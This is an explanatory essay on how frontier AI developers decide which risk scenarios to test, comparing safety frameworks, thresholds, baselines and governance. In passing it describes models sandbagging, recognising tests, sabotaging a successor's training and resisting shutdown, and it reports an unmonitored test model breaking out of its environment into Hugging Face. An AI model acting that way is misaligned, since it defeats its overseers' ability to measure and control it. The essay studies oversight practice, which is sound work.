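# How evaluators decide which AI failure scenarios are plausible enough to test

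## What evaluators choose between, and why they must choose

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a current example, a single model offered in two forms. Claude Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Claude Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields. A model's abilities emerge in training rather than being written in one at a time, so its developer learns which ones are dangerous largely by testing it.

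A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a company's network. A misalignment evaluation tests whether a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes misalignment tests of whether the model deceives users when its search tool is broken and whether it respects warnings. Evaluators can learn little about how a model will behave from a capability test, because a model that could do great harm may never do any.

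A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and how it responds to the results. METR, a research organisation that helped to invent such policies, counted twelve of them in its 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework calls for new safeguards. A developer also publishes a system card with a new model to report its tests, their results and the safeguards. On a separate schedule, Anthropic also publishes risk reports that assess all its models together.

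Every system card reflects a choice of what to test. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, explains that this choice is difficult partly because a general-purpose model, unlike nuclear power, has no clearly defined use and could contribute to harm in almost any field. Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, received OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, a week after OpenAI had sent updated versions. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

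Some tests also take far more people and time than others. An uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's chance of success at a task compared with the tools they would otherwise have, and it needs volunteers, supervision and weeks of work. Anthropic sometimes skips these trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

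### Five choices, followed through one example

An evaluator starts with a general worry, such as that a model will help a novice make a biological weapon. To turn that worry into a number, the evaluator chooses a risk area, a harmful outcome, a pathway, a proxy task and a passing score. The pathway is the chain of steps from the model's help or behaviour to the harm. The proxy task is one the evaluator can score safely in place of a step in the pathway.

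**Risk area.** The worry falls under biology and chemistry, which nearly all the frameworks in METR's survey cover. Other areas get less coverage, and the written criteria for including them differ between companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on a separate list of subjects for further research. Manipulation of the public is on neither list. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release.

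**Harmful outcome.** Biological harm can range from one poisoning to a pandemic, so the evaluator sets a minimum severity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. An attack that killed 200 people and injured few others would therefore meet the second threshold but not the first. Setting a minimum excludes smaller crimes, which may well be more likely. OpenAI has other safety measures for harms below the higher threshold.

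The pathway specifies the actor, the weapon and the model's help. In OpenAI's scenario, the actor is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, the weapon is a known one, and the help counts only if it goes meaningfully beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of the actor's background, and its scenario extends to deploying the weapon. These choices exclude an expert who designs a new weapon and a model that runs laboratory equipment by itself. Developers who worry about those cases need other thresholds and tests, and both companies have some.

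Evaluators can't let a novice build a biological weapon to see what happens, so they use proxy tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, whose system card appeared in September 2026, Anthropic used three automated tests. The first consists of long virology tasks that cover the design of a whole process. The second consists of multiple-choice virology questions, some with images. The third tests whether the model can get designs past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. These tests don't measure lab skill, the ability to buy materials without attracting notice, or the patience to continue after a failure. Uplift trials and expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model, measure some of this but cost much more.

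A proxy can also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic intends to retire the DNA-screening test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically. The automatic grader may reject a valid approach or pass a design that produces nothing functional.

**Passing score.** In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the passing score is the level at which the evaluator treats the result as a warning, so a high score is bad news. Anthropic set that level at 0.80 for the long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the multiple-choice test, the level was the human expert average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. On the DNA-screening test, a "low concern" result required success on all ten target pathogens by at least one method, and the model succeeded on one.

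These cut-offs ignore differences of degree. A model that scores 0.79 is nearly the same as one that scores 0.81, and a model that scored 0.25 on the multiple-choice test would beat the average expert while missing three questions in four. The scores also don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" its threshold for help to novices, found it difficult to say so with full confidence, and applied the corresponding safeguards anyway.

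### Four meanings of "plausible"

Developers and their critics argue over these choices in terms of what is plausible, and they use the word in at least four ways.

In its weakest use, "plausible" means only that someone can describe a causal pathway to the harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a risk as plausible if one can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables. METR likewise describes threat models, the accounts of who or what causes a harm and by which steps, as "plausible pathways" to catastrophe. The novice with a chatbot easily meets this standard, but so do many chains of events that nobody expects to happen.

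Lawyers are more familiar with reasonable foreseeability, the test of whether a careful person in the developer's position would have anticipated the scenario. OpenAI uses the idea in its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers "foreseeable and material risks" of severe harm. Google DeepMind, in a passage that METR reproduces, derives its thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Fewer paths are foreseeable than can be described, but how many depends on who is judging, since a virologist and a software engineer will anticipate different accidents.

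Someone who calls a scenario plausible may also mean that its chance of happening exceeds some figure, say one in a thousand per year. Nuclear engineers can often calculate such chances from records of component failure, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative and that any numbers often come from experts. It also holds that an unlikely risk can be credible, since some harms are large enough to justify preparing for low-probability events. On that view, a scenario with a sound pathway can deserve a test even if its probability is tiny.

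Finally, a staged situation may be plausible in the sense that it resembles real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a section on misalignment in "realistic work environments" and another that forecasts misbehaviour by simulating the model's deployment on the company's internal coding work. This kind of plausibility is a property of the test and is independent of how likely the harm is. A test can reproduce an office down to the email signatures and still concern a harm that will never occur.

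Even a single document can use "plausible" in different senses. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic calls it "plausible" that a misaligned system with extensive access could raise the odds of a global catastrophe, which is a claim about the world. In the same card, the scale that experts used to grade attack plans gives one point out of three for "plausible structure" with significant gaps. Much of the disagreement over far-fetched tests comes from the same mixing of senses. Critics who call a scenario implausible usually mean that it is improbable or that the staging is artificial, and developers don't address either complaint by replying that a pathway exists.

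### Two errors, and the reach of a good result

Evaluators can err by testing for a scenario that will not happen or by missing one that will. The first error takes time and specialists away from other scenarios, and it may lead to safeguards that hinder legitimate biologists. The Frontier Model Forum warns developers against "becoming overly speculative" for this reason. The second error is worse, because the harm comes without warning and no safeguards have been designed for it.

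Both errors are hard to detect afterwards. If nobody ever attempts the attack a developer tested for, the scenario may have been implausible, or safeguards added after the test may have deterred people. An omitted scenario produces no score, so a reader of the system card has no reason to notice the gap.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an early and clear statement of this problem. It reduces current practice to four steps. Evaluators assess how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and act if it succeeds. If it fails, they infer that it is probably safe to release, an inference that depends on three assumptions.

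The evaluators must have considered every relevant route to harm. Their proxy tasks must be necessary steps, so that a model that fails the proxy could not succeed at the real task another way. They must also have drawn out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. The later paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them after several. The original score was accurate for the test as run but badly understated the model's ability.

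Barnett and Thiergart think the assumptions may be defensible for misuse by people. In that case, evaluators need to find only what an attacker could find, and they can give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no such limit for a model acting on its own. It might notice routes that no human considered, or underperform on purpose. Forecasts about the next model also depend on milder abilities appearing as a warning before the dangerous ones, early enough for someone to act.

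They proposed that regulators make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and that regulators halt development where the justification is inadequate. Without that justification, they argued, nobody should draw conclusions about a model "beyond the specific tests". Requiring publication is a modest step, but the rule on halting development is drastic. They acknowledged that many of the assumptions could not be well justified at the time, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have stopped frontier development in 2024.

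Developers have since adopted some of the reasoning but not the halt. OpenAI now treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a numbered claim in its argument about misalignment and gives it a separate section.

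A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends more on the testers' assumptions than a finding that it has one. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help the novice, so better elicitation would only confirm what it assumes. The same card has a separate threshold for novel weapons, which concerns whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of this threshold, citing its weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment. That conclusion holds only if the testers drew out the model's best performance and tested the relevant tasks.

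Misalignment tests are nearly always in this harder position. A honeypot, a test that gives a model a chance to misbehave while seemingly unobserved, can catch a model doing wrong. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that it can never provide robust evidence that a model is aligned, since a capable model might recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its own risk assessment, saying that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

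## The written criteria, and the risks they admit or exclude

OpenAI and Meta each publish a checklist for deciding which risks their safety frameworks cover. Google and Anthropic mostly publish the capability thresholds they settled on and say less about how they decided. The Frontier Model Forum has described what the risks in its members' frameworks have in common.

OpenAI published its checklist in April 2025, in the second version of the Preparedness Framework. A risk that passes becomes a "Tracked Category", so OpenAI measures the relevant capability at every deployment the framework covers and prepares safeguards before a model needs them. To pass, a risk must meet five criteria at once:

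- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI leads to a severe harm.
- Measurable: evaluators can test for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model ends in harm above the framework's minimum severity.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor, using existing tools but no frontier AI.
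- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

A risk that doesn't meet OpenAI's criteria can still become a "Research Category". OpenAI then develops threat models and tests for it, but sets no capability threshold that could delay a release.

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, has four criteria. Three closely match OpenAI's, requiring the outcome to be catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The remaining criterion, "plausible", requires a causal pathway and at least one "simulatable" threat scenario along it. Meta's definition of plausibility therefore includes much of what OpenAI lists separately as measurability.

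OpenAI says in a footnote that its criteria drew partly on an earlier version of Meta's framework. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which published a similar list of four features two months after OpenAI's revision. Because the three lists were not developed independently, their similarity is weaker evidence that the criteria are right than it would otherwise be.

The Forum's four features are heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. It says that frameworks are "especially valuable" for risks that share these features, so a developer could include a risk with only three of them without contradicting the Forum. The Forum also sets scale lower than OpenAI does, at tens of billions of dollars of damage.

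Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. For each path, Google works out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need and uses that set as a threshold. It applies this method to four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and machine-learning research together with misalignment. Google picked these domains because its early research suggested that serious risks were most likely to arise there. Likelihood is therefore an explicit part of Google's choice, but OpenAI's and Meta's criteria don't mention it.

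The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) simply names four thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the fourth covers AI that can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic promises to state its criteria for choosing threat models in its periodic risk reports.

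| | Pathway | Scale of harm | Comparison | Speed or permanence | Need for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Identifiable | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tools of 2021, for example | Required | Required |
| Meta | Identifiable | Large-scale and devastating | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Required | Scenario must be simulatable |
| Frontier Model Forum | Credible, even if unlikely | Many people severely harmed, or tens of billions of dollars | Existing tools such as search engines | Typical feature | Not listed |
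| Google | Main foreseeable paths | Severe, with some lower thresholds for "significant" harm | No generative AI, for misuse | Not listed | Not listed |
| Anthropic | Written into each threshold | Catastrophic, such as an existential threat | AI models of 2023, for novel weapons | Irreversibility, for misalignment | Narrows one threshold |

### Passing every criterion at once

Plausibility, as OpenAI and Meta define it, rules out very little, because no link in the causal chain has to be likely. Most exclusions therefore come from the other criteria, none of which concerns probability. A risk has to meet all of them. An evaluator who followed either checklist to the letter would track a far-fetched attack that takes an hour but leave out a likely harm that takes ten years and that governments could partly repair.

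Before applying its five criteria, OpenAI makes what it calls a holistic assessment of whether a capability presents a "real risk" of severe harm, drawing on its own research, outside experts and government. It may well consider likelihood at that stage, but it publishes no figure or rule for it. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an excluded risk failed the holistic assessment or one of the five criteria.

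### Slow harms

The last criterion on both checklists requires a harm to be either fast or irremediable. A harm that takes decades still qualifies if nobody could stop or repair it, so the criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and at least partly curable. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will fail this criterion. It calls them serious and handles them through other safety processes outside the framework.

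People often can't tell in advance whether they will be able to repair a slow harm. Meta, for example, is still studying the risk that a society will rely on AI until people lose the skill to supervise it. In the early years, any organisation could retrain its staff, so an evaluator would have to call the harm repairable and exclude it. By the time the harm was clearly permanent, a test before release would be of little use.

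OpenAI has interpreted the criterion broadly at least once. It tracks AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research, partly because the risk is "potentially irremediable". Faster research doesn't kill anyone directly, but OpenAI worries that new capabilities would appear faster than its oversight could adapt, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. That is a good reason to track self-improvement, but people who want other indirect harms tracked could make the same argument. Mass manipulation, for instance, might also lead through several steps to an irreversible disaster.

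Anthropic's wording deals with delayed harm more directly. Its misalignment threshold covers sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Sabotage meets this threshold as soon as it raises the odds in this way, even if the catastrophe comes years later. An AI system that quietly corrupted its successor's training would qualify, even though nobody would be harmed immediately.

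### Harms without a test

Developers have a practical reason to insist that risks be measurable. A safety framework ties safeguards to test results, so a threshold that nobody can measure will never trigger a safeguard. A company that listed an unmeasurable risk anyway could give the impression that it was managing that risk.

Still, whether a test exists depends on the state of evaluation science, not on how dangerous the risk is. Requiring a test removes the least understood risks first, which reflects a general bias toward what is easy to measure. Meta's requirement that a scenario can be simulated has the same effect. Evaluators can copy a company network and watch a model attack it within days, but they can't simulate twenty years of declining human skill.

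Evaluators may leave a scenario off the list even if they can simulate it. For physical autonomy, meaning AI that controls machines such as drones, Meta sketches a simulated test in which the model would have to fly a drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture in a house. Meta still classifies the risk as emerging because it considers the evaluation methods too immature.

The need for measurement can also limit what a company tests after it has included a risk in its criteria. Anthropic's research threshold covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it finds that field "more tractable to assess", but also because AI systems are probably strong in it and faster AI research could bring on all the other threats. Even so, Anthropic revised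 the threshold in July 2026 and conceded that it had been hard to make measurable.

Developers sometimes treat their own ignorance as grounds for caution. A model reaches Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness when Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. If a model might be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), OpenAI suggests assuming a conservative upper bound on its ability. Meta's highest risk level can include novel risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot bound. OpenAI and Meta apply these rules when they assess a model, but when they choose which risks to assess, the same lack of knowledge counts against including a risk.

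The Forum takes a middle position, accepting unlikely risks but not overly speculative ones. It gives no rule for telling the two apart and concedes that developers have only limited evidence about pathways to harm. Its list of agreed domains is more permissive than its warning against speculation. The list includes advanced autonomous behaviour, which covers models that pursue unintended goals or rapidly improve themselves, though the Forum describes these risks as entirely novel and without established methods of assessment. Read strictly, OpenAI's measurability criterion would exclude much of that domain for now. The Forum expects to add domains as evidence and expert consensus develop, so which risks count as speculative seems to depend on expert agreement.

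### New compared with what?

The "net new" criterion depends on a baseline, the set of tools that people would have without the model. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, both for this criterion and for its biology threshold. Google uses a world without generative AI as the baseline for its misuse thresholds. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

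Fixed baselines like these measure the whole contribution of AI. A moving baseline compares a model with what is already available when it is released, including rivals' models. According to the Forum, Microsoft considers the uplift its models provide over currently available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download.

The choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 1% chance of making a certain weapon with the tools of 2021, and that each company requires new safeguards for any model that adds at least two percentage points. Five companies release models in turn, each adding one point to what the best earlier model offered. None of the models reaches the threshold if the baseline moves with each release, but the second one does if the baseline stays at 2021. By the fifth release, the novice's chance has risen to 6%, a gradual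 increase that the Forum calls "risk creep".

A moving baseline could also drop a danger from the list of risks because it had become widespread. As more companies release models that can help with an attack, the attack becomes easier to carry out with existing tools, so it looks less "net new". OpenAI and Meta guard against this by not counting AI among the existing tools in their criterion.

Meta may not follow that rule in its measurements, however. Its glossary defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Meta could therefore include a risk in its framework because it is new relative to a world without AI, but give a model a low score on that risk because earlier AI had already provided most of the help.

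Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. The Forum argues that they could handicap a careful developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and that they ignore changes in the world unrelated to AI. They also become harder to test against over time, because evaluators can't give a control group the internet as it was in 2021.

For automated research, companies compare a model's effect with past progress, though this baseline can be disputed. A doubling of the rate of AI progress can meet Anthropic's threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that it would not treat the threshold as crossed if progress stayed level but would have been much slower without AI tools. Its reason was that a level trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. A strict "net new" comparison would treat the threshold as crossed in this case, because it measures progress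 against what would have happened without AI.

### Rivals' models and accepted risk

Even a company with a fixed baseline can consider competitors' behaviour when it decides how much risk to accept. Under its own framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two threshold levels, without comparable protection. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

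The conditions slow a race to the bottom but don't prevent one. If a rival releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, OpenAI could keep modest ones and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk protects less than it seems to, because once one unprotected model is in circulation, a second adds little to the overall risk.

Google reasons the same way when it judges whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the risk added by its own release "likely low". Its framework does not include OpenAI's conditions for this reasoning. Google also argues that some safeguards protect society only if the whole industry adopts them.

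That argument has merit, because an attacker who can download an equally capable model gains nothing by breaking the safeguards on Google's. But it depends on the models being equally capable for that attacker's purpose, and a company that wants to release its own model has an interest in believing they are. Each company can also be right that its own contribution to the risk is small while the total risk keeps rising.

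Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and says that it cannot follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small. If it relies on a marginal argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. Publication would let readers see any upward creep in the risk Anthropic accepts, but would not stop it alone.

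### Persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour, but dropped it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said the risks did not fit the framework's criteria and pointed to its definition of severe harm. An influence campaign that swings an election could badly damage a country without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also thought many remedies had to come from society at large, and it cited its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

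OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the change, says the company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse. These measures can limit harm, but none of them sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must delay a release.

Google moved in the other direction that September by adding harmful manipulation to its framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It advises against security measures that would seriously hamper innovation because it accepts that the harm would arrive more slowly than in its other scenarios and that society could defend itself. Google therefore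 considers speed when deciding how strong the safeguards should be, while OpenAI and Meta use it to decide whether to include a risk at all.

Persuasion returned to OpenAI's documents on 28 May, when the company published its legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026). The framework formally lists harmful manipulation beside cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. But OpenAI estimates severity and probability only for the other three, and the manipulation section has none of their graded risk tiers, so evaluators have no threshold to test against.

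Meta has no category for political persuasion, but it includes persuasion for profit. One of its cyber outcomes is large-scale fraud, including "pig butchering", in which a scammer builds a relationship with a victim over a long period before taking their money. This kind of scam fits Meta's last criterion poorly because it is slow and victims or banks sometimes recover part of the loss. However, Meta can count the loss in dollars, which it can't do for a change in public opinion.

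Whether monitoring after release is enough, as OpenAI suggests, depends on how the manipulation happens. Investigators can look for an operator who runs openly persuasive conversations on a large scale, but a hidden slant in the model itself would call for a test before release. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory because the field is so new. Google also calls the research nascent, yet it set a threshold for manipulation.

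### Nuclear weapons

In the same April 2025 revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from tracked to research status, even though few people would dispute that nuclear weapons meet any definition of severe harm. It gave two main reasons, which have different implications for testing.

One reason is the physical difficulty of building a weapon, which requires fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction), specialised equipment and ballistics. If those are the real obstacles, a chatbot that explains weapon design adds little to the danger. Meta relies on the same argument, describing the strong bottleneck as access to materials rather than the expert information a model could provide. This empirical claim gives evaluators some reason to spend their time on other risks.

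OpenAI's other reason is that much of the expertise needed to make a working weapon is classified, so the company says nobody can fully study the matter outside a classified setting. A private company's staff can't write a good test because they lack the answers and could not lawfully publish them, though a government laboratory might be able to. But this secrecy isn't evidence that the risk is low. OpenAI says it will work with US national security bodies on how to assess the risk, which is the appropriate response to a problem of access.

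OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons and tests whether they do, but it gave up a capability threshold that would have triggered further safeguards. It also says nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones, and gives them priority in its research.

Other frameworks are inconsistent in how they cover nuclear and radiological threats. Google's weapons threshold covers them together with chemical and biological ones. OpenAI's legal framework also lists all four in the title of its weapons category, but its middle tier covers only help with biological or chemical threats, and the examples in its top tier are mainly biological. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds now name only chemical and biological weapons. A developer whose framework uses the phrase "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" may therefore not have a test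 for each.

### Autonomous replication

Autonomous replication and adaptation is a model's ability to keep itself running, copy itself, obtain money or computing power, and resist shutdown. It was once a prominent threshold in safety frameworks. Anthropic demoted it in October 2024 and OpenAI in April 2025, and Meta now lists it among the scenarios that need more research.

Their reasons differ. Anthropic said it first adopted the threshold to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that replication at the levels it had first considered did not require its stronger safeguards. It replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, and its current policy has no separate threshold for replication. OpenAI split up its old category of model autonomy. It kept self-improvement as a tracked risk and moved replication to research because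 it judged that the threat model was not yet mature enough.

Anthropic's reason is a judgement about danger that new evidence about what models do could overturn. OpenAI's reason is harder to test. A threat model matures when people work on it, and OpenAI promised to do that work but did not say what a mature threat model would contain or when it would decide. Under its framework, OpenAI would respond to progress on replication by making it a tracked category, so the decision to track it is also the main safeguard.

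OpenAI's definition narrows the replication category further by requiring that the model cause severe harm by replicating and committing illegal acts "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". A model that broke into a company's servers to run copies of itself would use cybersecurity capabilities, so OpenAI would handle it under that category. This avoids counting one danger twice, but it leaves replication with only the cases where a model spreads by ordinary means, such as renting servers with stolen money. That may be why the threat model looked thin.

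This arrangement relies heavily on the cybersecurity category. In the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critic noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, and was moderately worried about where its thresholds lay. Long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, is another research category. For a model with this ability, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment only if the model has also reached a High or Critical threshold in a tracked area.

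In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that was being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The breach involved escaping a controlled environment, a step in many replication scenarios, but it is not evidence of replication.

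According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, isolating its test environments more strictly, and extending its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools. It also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to reflect the capabilities of future models and the environments in which they run. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still applied the existing cybersecurity threshold, and Astra was the first model it placed at the Critical level. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue, and said a framework to codify the practice was still in preparation.

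## Who sets the bar

The written criteria leave a lot to judgement, so the list of scenarios depends on who applies them and what evidence those people see. At the large developers, company executives mostly make these decisions, and outsiders usually take part by invitation. California and the European Union have started to set parts of the list by law.

### Inside the companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, approves the threat model for each tracked risk. It also receives the periodic reviews of the research categories, so a proposal to start tracking autonomous replication would normally pass through it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

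The group only makes recommendations about releases. Leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. By then, others have already chosen the threat models and run the tests.

Most of the evidence also comes from inside OpenAI. Staff run automated tests on each model and compile the results, and the group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or expert red teaming. OpenAI hires outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and finds their help "available and feasible". The group "may opt" for an independent opinion on the evidence, and the wording of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is similarly permissive. OpenAI says external experts inform its threat models, but neither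 document commits it to getting an outsider's approval for them.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many people do this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Meta gives most of the authority to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the officer. They assign each model a risk level and decide whether it is ready for release. The scenarios come from workshops, which outside specialists attend "where relevant". Meta accepts that it has to work with government officials on certain risks because they have knowledge it lacks, and that it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework anonymously, but under the protocol Meta is developing, every report ultimately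 goes to the same two executives and an internal governance team.

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google described a more dispersed arrangement in which corporate governance bodies would approve its response to a dangerous model. It gave three internal councils as examples.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, have final approval over each risk report. Company experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment before the two decide. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects part of the board.

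Under the July version, the board and the trust must themselves approve a risk report only if a marginal-risk argument plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version by the research organisation GovAI, describes a wider trigger that covers any decision partly based on such an argument. Interpreting the policy is one of the scaling officer's duties, so the officer could end up deciding whether the role is major, and with it whether the two executives' approval is enough.

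The board must approve any change to the policy itself, including changes to the four capability thresholds, after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides on them. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it placed Astra at that level under the existing thresholds.

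### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve published frameworks with risk management in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, scored every company on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. The highest score was Anthropic's, at 34%, the lowest was 8%, for the Canadian developer Cohere, and the median was 18%.

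The researchers allow that the scores are low partly because the standard is unrealistic for a young industry. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

Risk identification is the part of the study closest to the choice of scenarios. It covers how a company classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones, and models the steps from each risk to a harm. The median score was 16%, and combining the companies' best practices would yield 47%. Most companies scored near zero on searching for unknown risks. They start from set categories of risk, such as weapons and cyber attacks, and describe no process for finding others.

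The researchers also ask companies to publish the risk models they rejected. Readers currently can't tell whether a company rejected a scenario missing from its framework or never thought of it. When publishing these models, companies could leave out details that would help an attacker.

The companies also scored low on governance, which is harder to excuse because they could copy existing arrangements from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, though Anthropic got 75%.

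However, Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than its documents say. They checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and they acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective. Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten their frameworks, so their scores apply to older versions.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) relies on companies' own frameworks. Each large developer must publish one that covers its internal use of its models as well as public releases. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the legal meaning of "violation" is still unclear. The fines may encourage companies to write vaguely, because it is easier to tell when a company has broken a precise promise.

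SB 53 also sets a minimum size of harm but no minimum probability. The developer has to address foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The developer first judges what is foreseeable, and a court might later have to decide whether that judgement was reasonable.

The legal minimum is far below the thresholds that companies choose, such as the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI therefore meets the legal definition in a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy. Anyone who reads only the better-known policies will miss part of what the companies have to assess.

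New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's.

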